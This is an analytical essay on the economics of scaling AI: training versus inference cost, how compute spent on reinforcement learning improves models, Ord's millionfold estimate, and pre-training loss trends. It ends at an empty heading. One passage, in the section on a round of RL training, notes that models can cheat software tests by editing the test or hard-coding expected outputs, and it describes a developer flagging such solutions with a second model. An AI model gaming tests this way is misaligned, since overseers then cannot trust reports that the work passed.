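A developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If an extra $100 million of training improves 10 billion answers, it adds one cent to the cost of each. If the developer gets the same improvement by having the model reason 30 times as long, a one-cent answer costs 30 cents, no matter how many answers the developer sells.

However, the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level, with a median of 50-fold. He also estimated the cost of reaching a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, counting both the number of tokens each model uses and the price per token. The median fall was 73-fold a year, but other ways of averaging the same data gave falls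 from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, so only the direction and rough scale are secure.

### The cost of agents' longest tasks

Even when computation gets cheaper, the newest results can become less affordable if developers spend ever more to get them. Ord examined this using an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the time a person would need to do it. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a task of that length costs $20, the hourly cost is $10.

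Ord estimated the hourly costs of AI models from METR's chart for GPT-5, which plots several models' time horizons against the money spent per task. On each curve he marked a sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, beyond which a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by 1% or less. At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost far more. GPT-5's hourly cost rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable growth in inference spending, but he warned that the sample was small and that the prices for OpenAI's models looked too high.

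The AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that an agent's bill can rise for two reasons, only one of which is a warning sign. The first is that the agent is doing more work. If a person costs $100 an hour, an agent that spends $3 on a one-hour task and $24 on an eight-hour task costs 3% as much as the person both times. The second, which is the warning sign, is that the agent spends more on the same work. If its cost for the same one-hour task rises from $3 to $30, it is still cheaper than the person, but such increases can happen only so many times before it isn't. Redwood suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts used invented data, so they illustrated the idea without testing it.

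A later LessWrong analysis, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, used METR's data to test whether longer time horizons came from higher running costs. For each model, it compared the cost of successful runs on tasks near the model's 50% horizon with what METR's human professionals would have cost. Current leading models cost roughly 3% as much as the humans, and the ratio had not risen as horizons grew. The analysis then counted a run as a success only if it also stayed under a cost cap. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost.

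The disagreement arises largely because Ord divided a spending limit by a time horizon. The horizontal axis of METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task. To reach its full horizon, a model has to succeed at some tasks well beyond that length, so the limit must be high enough to pay for them. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while his method implies a budget of more than $10.

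For METR's tasks, the reply's evidence is stronger than Ord's. It covers more models and newer ones, and Ord's upward trend depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, for which METR had used the prices of o1, an expensive model. The 3% figure is less reliable than the flat trend because it leaves out failed runs, and models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures noticeably raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but did not produce an upward trend. The analysis also had to estimate most costs from token counts and average prices.

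Tasks beyond a model's horizon are still expensive. A July note from METR (2026) depicts agents' returns to spending as flattening sooner than people's, which its author thinks is accurate for most tasks today. *On economics of A(S)I agents* uses a model by Ord in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each equal stretch of a task. If the chance of success is 50% at the horizon, it is 1 in 16 at four times that length. A company would need an average of 16 attempts per success, each about four times as expensive as one at the horizon, while a person's bill would only quadruple. In an updated version, the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. One plausible setting reduces the 16 attempts to four, but the cost still rises steeply. In both versions, a person must also check which attempt worked, and the post argues that for complex tasks this costs more than the compute.

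Falling prices limit how long such a barrier can last. If a new capability costs ten times too much at first, a 50-fold annual fall in price would make it affordable in about seven months, and a ninefold fall in just over a year. The value of a task may also rise faster than its length. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, one contributor objects to assuming that a task twice as long is exactly twice as valuable. The contributor cites OpenAI's argument that stronger models lead to better products and wider use, which bring in revenue to pay for more compute.

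## How compute spent on reinforcement learning improves results

A second chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed accuracy on AIME rising with the compute spent on RL training. As Ord reads it, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, a little over half the gain from the same increase in inference compute. But in 2024 developers were spending so little on RL that they could multiply it many times at a small cost.

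### One round of training

A round of RL begins with a batch of tasks whose answers a computer can check. In most of their experiments, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 48 mathematics problems per round. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, or 768 in all, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A program marked each final answer right or wrong, and the training program then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

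advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The updated model then starts on the next batch. This method is called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). DeepSeek used it for R1, and many developers use some version of it.

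If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and they have to replace those tasks as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues dropped a problem for good once the model solved it 90% of the time. The company Reflection gathered several million tasks for Beam, a model for coding and reasoning, and kept nearly one million, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model can also cheat on a software test by changing the test or by writing the expected output into its program, and training would then reinforce the cheating. To prevent this, Reflection had a second model inspect the software solutions that passed, and gave no credit for those the second model flagged.

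### Where the compute goes

Generating the attempts usually takes most of the time in RL, even though learning from a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of RL time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that it also used most of the energy in RL for Olmo 3, a family of open models. The share depends on the length of the answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) measured 49% with answers as long as those in ordinary customer traffic, and 58% with answers lengthened to imitate long reasoning.

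Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one, whereas in pre-training it can process thousands of tokens of existing text at once. Attempts also vary widely in how long they take. During Beam's training, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and about one round in five included an attempt that took more than six hours.

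If every chip waited for the slowest attempt, most would be idle. Reflection instead used 8,576 chips to generate attempts continuously and up to 1,920 to update the model. The model could therefore change during an attempt, and the tokens used for training came from a version that was, on average, five updates old. Khatri and colleagues, who used 64 of their 80 chips for generation, found that a similar arrangement reached about the same final accuracy as a more conventional one with much less compute.

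RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training, so comparisons in FLOP understate RL's share of the cost.

### Little feedback from long tasks

In pre-training, the model can learn from every token because the text always contains the right answer. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord measures the available information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He estimates that a token of text provides at most 16 bits early in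 pre-training and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict much of the text.

An RL task marked only right or wrong provides at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.29 bits when p is 5%. With 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late in pre-training. With a million tokens, which Ord thinks is a reasonable guess for the hardest tasks o3 could do, the gap grows to about 3 million. Training agents to do longer tasks therefore becomes less efficient as the tasks lengthen, unless developers find ways to mark the intermediate steps.

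These are upper limits on what a model could learn. As Ord points out, they don't measure how much it does learn, and a bit about whether a proof works may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly affects breadth, so that RL makes models much better at the tasks they practise but helps less with others. Beam's results are some evidence against a strong version of this. Reflection reports that the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of RL with no search or browsing tasks. Its mathematics and coding scores also held up while it trained only on software engineering. But all of these tasks require careful reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence about less similar skills.

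### Catching up with pre-training

RL could still be a bargain, because developers started from such a small base. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 unit on RL, and then keeps multiplying the RL part by ten:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
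| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning (RL). The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 9% to the total, and the first two together roughly double it. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, the first two gains take 99 extra units and the third takes another 900. While RL compute is catching up with pre-training compute, models can therefore improve much faster than the growth in total compute would suggest.

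Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025, examined how long such rapid growth in RL compute could last. OpenAI had said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly referring to RL, and it released o3 only about four months after o1. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total within perhaps a year and could then grow only as fast as the total. Growth of tenfold every four months amounts to three tenfold increases a year, while fourfold annual growth amounts to only 0.6 of a tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase kept improving results by the same amount, RL's yearly contribution would fall by a factor of five.

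The timing depended on how much further RL compute could grow, which was hard to tell. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 chip-hours, put the share for R1-Zero, a closely related model, at only 3.75%. Some reasoning models used less than 1%, but they had first been trained on reasoning written by other models. A company at 4% could multiply its RL compute by 25 before it matched pre-training, while one at 20% could multiply it by only five.

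Since then, at least some developers have caught up. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that RL for Grok 4 used about as much compute as pre-training. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, produced Composer 1.5 by increasing RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model had, and that coding ability kept improving. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading companies were concentrating on scaling RL and that major gains were coming from it.

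Beam's RL run was larger than any in the published experiments. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, to generate more than 100 million attempts, and saw no sign of a plateau. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. If the chips averaged 5% of their peak speed, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the RL stage used about as much compute as pre-training.

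The largest companies don't publish the split, so outsiders can't tell whether or when they reached this point. Epoch AI warned that progress in reasoning models might slow afterward, but the ECI trend for those models had no obvious bend by September 2026. Either the companies had not yet reached this point, or other improvements made up for slower growth in RL compute. Epoch AI had allowed for the second possibility, noting that better data and methods might have caused most of the early progress.

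It also warned that developers might run short of suitable tasks. At least for Reflection, this has become more of an expense than a barrier. Reflection found that the tasks it bought were good but expensive and that open-source tasks needed heavy filtering, so it built its own systems to generate tasks.

### Ord's millionfold estimate

Ord expects RL to become a poor investment once it has caught up. In October 2025 he estimated that it would take a millionfold increase in RL compute to improve models as much as one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He gets there by combining three estimates:

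1. Each GPT generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before.
2. A 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute.
3. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so 1,000-fold (three orders) becomes 1,000,000-fold (six).

The third comes from the o1 charts, where each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 percentage points for inference and 16 or 17 for RL. Ord rounds this to a ratio of two, so the rise from 20% to 80%, which took 100 times the inference compute, would take 10,000 times the RL compute. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, it would take about 4,300 times the RL compute. But a later OpenAI chart that combines o1 and o3 supports Ord's rounding, since accuracy rose by 62 points over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

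Ord also checked the ratio against the number of tokens that different models need. o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the ratio predicts for a tenfold difference in RL compute. He found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, but OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used, so that comparison is only weak evidence.

The second estimate is the least secure, because it rests partly on a 2021 study of game-playing agents. Small errors also change the answer a lot, because the chain of estimates multiplies orders of magnitude. If RL needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference, instead of twice as many, the answer would be about 30,000-fold, more than thirty times smaller.

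Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra inference often looks like a more efficient use of compute than RL for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it calls the evidence on RL thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart and the slope depends on a few points. Training methods have also probably improved since o1. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method's accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO's. Doubling Ord's slope would reduce his millionfold increase in compute to a thousandfold increase, but the experiments used far less compute than o1 and can't show that OpenAI achieved a similar improvement.

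The shallower slope means that RL becomes less efficient as it goes on. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training at every level, its curve would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. Longer attempts could explain the loss of efficiency. DeepSeek's chart for R1 shows the average attempt growing from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of rounds, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many rounds. That would halve the slope. But developers can limit the growth. Reflection penalised long answers, and their median length changed by at most a third when the mix of tasks stayed the same.

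A more basic objection is that Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference applies only where both can still improve the score. RL also raises the score at which longer reasoning stops helping. For example, Epoch AI says that earlier models could not do many of METR's tasks with any amount of inference. Taken literally, the exchange rate also implies that a model with almost no RL could match Grok 4 by reasoning 100 times as long, which is hard to believe of a model that has never learned to use that much reasoning.

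Reflection tested Beam on a software benchmark at several stages of its training run, with different limits on reasoning. RL improved the score at the same answer length and extended the range over which longer reasoning helped. With the highest reasoning limit, the model scored 35% about four fifths of the way through the run and 41% at the end, when longer reasoning was still improving its score.

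Ord accepts that RL lets models make use of longer reasoning, and thinks most of RL's benefit comes from this. He is concerned that customers then have to pay for the longer reasoning every time they use the model. Epoch AI expects this cost to be temporary, because the price of a given level of performance falls so quickly. How much of RL's benefit comes from longer reasoning is a separate question. Ord's charts are reasonable evidence that early RL improved results less per tenfold increase in compute than inference did, but the millionfold figure is too sensitive to its assumptions to be useful for forecasting.

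### Controlled experiments

Company charts compare models that differ in many ways, so researchers have to hold the model and the tasks fixed to isolate the effect of RL compute. This is expensive, and the theory is still immature. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that finding good settings required several runs of each post-training stage.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the problem, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training, tested the model on them every 100 rounds, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

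R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ),

where R is accuracy after C chip-hours of RL and R₀ is accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose accuracy starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 5,000 chip-hours and B is 2. The model reaches 45% after 5,000 hours, 54% after 10,000 and 58% after 20,000, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

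In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the prediction. The curve gave a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the form researchers use for pre-training, gave a clearly wrong ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same results. Three repeat runs of a smaller experiment suggested that estimates of the ceiling are accurate to within about two percentage points.

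The researchers could then test whether a change in method raises the ceiling or only gets the model there sooner.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per round | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
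| A newer formula for weighting the updates | Higher ceiling |
| Generating attempts without pausing for updates | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Different ways of averaging and normalising scores | Mostly a change in efficiency |

Some of these effects depended on the rest of the method. When the researchers combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the reversals mostly changed efficiency and hardly moved the ceiling. The more precise arithmetic, for example, no longer made much difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one.

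Short attempts and small batches looked better early on but lost their lead as compute grew, so a small trial can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. The ceilings apply only to a fixed model and set of problems. The larger model used a sixth as much RL compute as the smaller one and still outperformed it, so a plateau in one experiment doesn't mean that RL in general has stopped working.

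Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed generation budget among the number of problems per round, attempts per problem, and rounds. In about 120,000 chip-hours of experiments on three models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the total budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, which tested up to 2,048 attempts per problem, 512 remained the best choice at the largest budgets.

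More attempts per problem made the model more reliable at the easy problems it could already do and helped it find rare successes on hard ones. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, 8 attempts have a 4% chance of including a success to learn from, and 512 have a 92% chance. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total number of attempts per round fixed.

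Some measures of RL performance don't flatten out as compute increases. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and rated them with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. The scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the trend held for runs with up to 100 times the compute of those used to fit it. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means the stronger agent would outscore the weaker one almost 80% of the time.

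Some of the flattening in other studies may come from measuring accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, whereas Elo has no upper limit. The agents also learned from scratch and were tiny compared with language models. Even in this simple setting, the raw game scores were too uneven to predict, and in one game the best model size did not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment follows a scaling law.

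### How pre-training affects the returns to RL

All these experiments started from a finished base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pre-training and RL in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess to keep the cost down. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of written-out reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles, where a model scored only if it found every correct move.

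Over the range they tested, their results fit the formula

R = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀),

where R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the model's error in predicting moves after pre-training, C is RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same gain, g. Pre-training helps twice. A lower error raises the whole line through f(L), and more pre-training data makes g larger, so the model also improves faster during RL. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematics. It also has some support from a commercial model. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writes that Cursor got better results from RL when it first reduced the model's pre-training error.

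RL was less useful when a model could try each puzzle many times. It clearly raised the chance that the first attempt was right, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right, which more pre-training often raised further. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves that the model was already likely to make. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made correct moves more likely even when their probability had been below 5%, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

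Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate that the best share of compute for RL rises with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share rises at first but then falls, and that pre-training should always get the most compute. The first estimate covers budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/20,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4, and the second result comes from a simplified mathematical model, so neither establishes how a leading company should divide its compute. A company may have good reason to use more compute for RL than either result suggests, because some skills, such as operating software through hundreds of steps, rarely appear in ordinary text.

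## How much of the gain came from each use of compute

RL improves a model's short answers and also makes longer reasoning useful, but only the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. The split between these gains therefore affects how expensive further progress will be. In October 2025, Ord estimated in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement in one early reasoning model, depending on the benchmark. Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had analysed the same data in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and attributed about half the improvement to longer reasoning and half to better short answers.

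### Comparing models at equal length

Ord needed a reasoning model and the model from which its developer had trained it. He chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like Ho and Berg, he assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed Claude 3.6. Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking or limit its length, so a single trained model provides scores at several lengths. The method has four steps:

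1. Plot each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the average number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Mark Claude 3.6's score at its own, much smaller, number of tokens. It falls a little below the line.
3. Measure the vertical gap between that score and the line. This is the gain at equal length, which Ord credits to RL.
4. Credit the rest of the improvement, from there up the line to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score, to longer reasoning.

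On MATH level 5, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions, the gap at equal length was 6 percentage points. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the 34-point total gain. Ord repeated this analysis on GPQA Diamond and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
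|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line is a poor fit near either end. This matters most on the mock AIME, where Claude 3.6 scored close to the bottom. Ord says that with any S-shaped curve, the gain at equal length is still much smaller than the rest of the gain, though the split is less extreme.

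### The same data in units of training compute

Ho and Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of several models from one company, and used it to find the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score. They then divided this by the older model's training compute to get the compute-equivalent gain. The gain was about 9 for o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and between 1 and 100 for the Claude models, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the older ones.

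To split the gain, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off as an intermediate point. They credited training with the gain from Claude 3.6 to this version, and inference with the further gain from switching thinking on. The two gains were about equal. Since they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2-fold from each.

Much of the disagreement with Ord comes from that halfway point. Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.6. Ho and Berg count the benefit of those extra tokens as training, while Ord counts it as inference. Ord's line gives a rough estimate of that benefit. On MATH level 5, it rises 28 points for 30 times the tokens, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so two to three times the tokens should add 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training instead of inference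 raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%. The same correction raises it to more than half on GPQA Diamond, but only to about a third on the mock AIME.

The answer also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in compute. On a typical S-shaped curve, going from 5% to 10% takes about as much extra compute as going from 50% to 68%. Measuring in compute therefore gives RL more credit on the mock AIME, where its 4-point gain came at the very bottom of the curve.

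Ord's division is better for working out what an answer costs, because a customer pays for extra tokens whether or not the company calls them thinking. Ho and Berg's figures are also rougher, because their curve attributes all the improvement within a family of models to more compute, although better methods caused some of it. This overstates the effect of compute, so their estimate of the compute-equivalent gain may be too low.

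### One pair of models

Both splits depend on a single pair of models. Ho and Berg looked for other pairs but found too few scores for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families and no compute estimates for Gemini.

The assumption about the base model has held up fairly well. Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2026 it published more evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which reports its models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any RL. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Better pre-training is therefore unlikely to explain much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead.

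Equal loss does not prove that Anthropic started from Claude 3.6, though. Ord points out that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements, the true gain from RL at equal length would be smaller than he estimated. But his estimate could also be too low, because Claude 3.6 had already been through post-training, and the comparison leaves out the gain from any RL in that post-training.

Reasoning also helps a great deal on all three benchmarks. Ho and Berg compared pairs of models across Epoch AI's whole collection and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. Reasoning models seemed hardly better at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than five points, but mathematics is a poor guide to how much each use of compute would contribute to those gains.

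### Two causes that depend on each other

Since long reasoning is useful only after RL, as Ord accepts, the split depends on which of the two comes first in the calculation. On MATH level 5, the scores relative to Claude 3.6 were:

| | Short answers | Reasoning 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL for reasoning | 0 | unknown |
| After RL for reasoning | +6 | +34 |

Ord adds RL first, for 6 points, and then longer reasoning, for 28, so longer reasoning accounts for 82% of the gain. Adding longer reasoning first could give a different split. If Claude 3.6 would have gained nothing from reasoning 30 times as long without further training, RL would account for all 34 points. Longer reasoning's share would then be 0% in this order and 41% when averaged across both orders. If Claude 3.6 would have gained 10 points, the average would be 56%. Neither analysis includes an experiment that measures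 this gain.

Ord's 82% is best read as the share of the gain that a customer loses by not paying for long answers. It doesn't imply that Anthropic could have kept 82% of the improvement without the RL.

### Training on the results of long reasoning

One answer to Ord's concern about costs is that developers can train models on the results of long reasoning, a form of distillation. They have a model reason at length about many problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. That model may then find similar solutions in fewer steps. Suppose a long answer costs 30 cents and a short one costs 1 cent. A million long answers cost $300,000. If training on them lets the next model do as well with short answers, the company recovers this one-time cost after about a million customer requests, not counting the cost of the extra training.

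Developers appear to have been doing this since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* notes that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 did well on the 2025 AIME, which suggests that xAI had trained it on reasoning models' outputs. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which had itself learned partly from an earlier version of R1. Ho and Berg gave this as one reason not to use the pair in their analysis. If the base model has already absorbed some of the benefits of RL and long reasoning, comparing it with its successor will understate those benefits.

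Neither example shows how much of the benefit remains. Some problems need intermediate steps however well a model has been trained, and each new model makes longer reasoning worthwhile on harder problems. Distillation therefore probably does more to lower the price of results that were new a year ago than the price of the newest results. That fits the rapid fall in the price of a given level of performance.

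### Whether pre-training stalled

Ord's argument also assumes that the growth of pre-training had stalled by late 2024, so that further progress had to come from RL and inference. This could mean that companies stopped using much more compute for pre-training, or that using more had stopped helping. The dispute has centred on GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Much smaller-scale rivals with long reasoning soon beat it on mathematics and science. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A piece listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Defenders of pre-training reply that GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas a generation usually means a hundredfold increase, so it should have brought only half a generation's improvement.

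OpenAI released data that bear on this in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the calculation takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages them:

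loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(true next token),

where N is the number of tokens. A loss of 0.91, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives for GPT-4, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. A loss of 0.76, the lowest figure it reports for an existing model, corresponds to about 47%.

The loss figures can be set beside scores on Anthropic's capability index, both of which oaoage lists for several OpenAI models:

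| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so its extra pre-training seems to have helped, although other changes may have contributed. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to RL. Since o3 also reasons at length, the 22 points are the combined effect of RL and inference, and loss figures can't separate the two.

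OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, except for GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If so, better pre-training contributed little to the speed-up that began in 2024, at least at OpenAI.

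Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the loss data and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of code from its own codebase, and Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokens were 5% longer (an invented figure), a loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old ones. That would be a bigger improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4.5 appears to make. But the change can't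 explain why the loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

Raschka thinks the new figures confirm that pre-training never plateaued and only attracted less attention than RL. He would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI gained little from extra pre-training compute in the flat years or used little extra. OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5 suggests that the flat years are at least partly due to using little extra compute.

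Loss can also fall without more compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired each year's public training methods with each year's public data in experiments with small models. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, so the proportions may differ for leading models.

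### How much compute Claude Mythos Preview used

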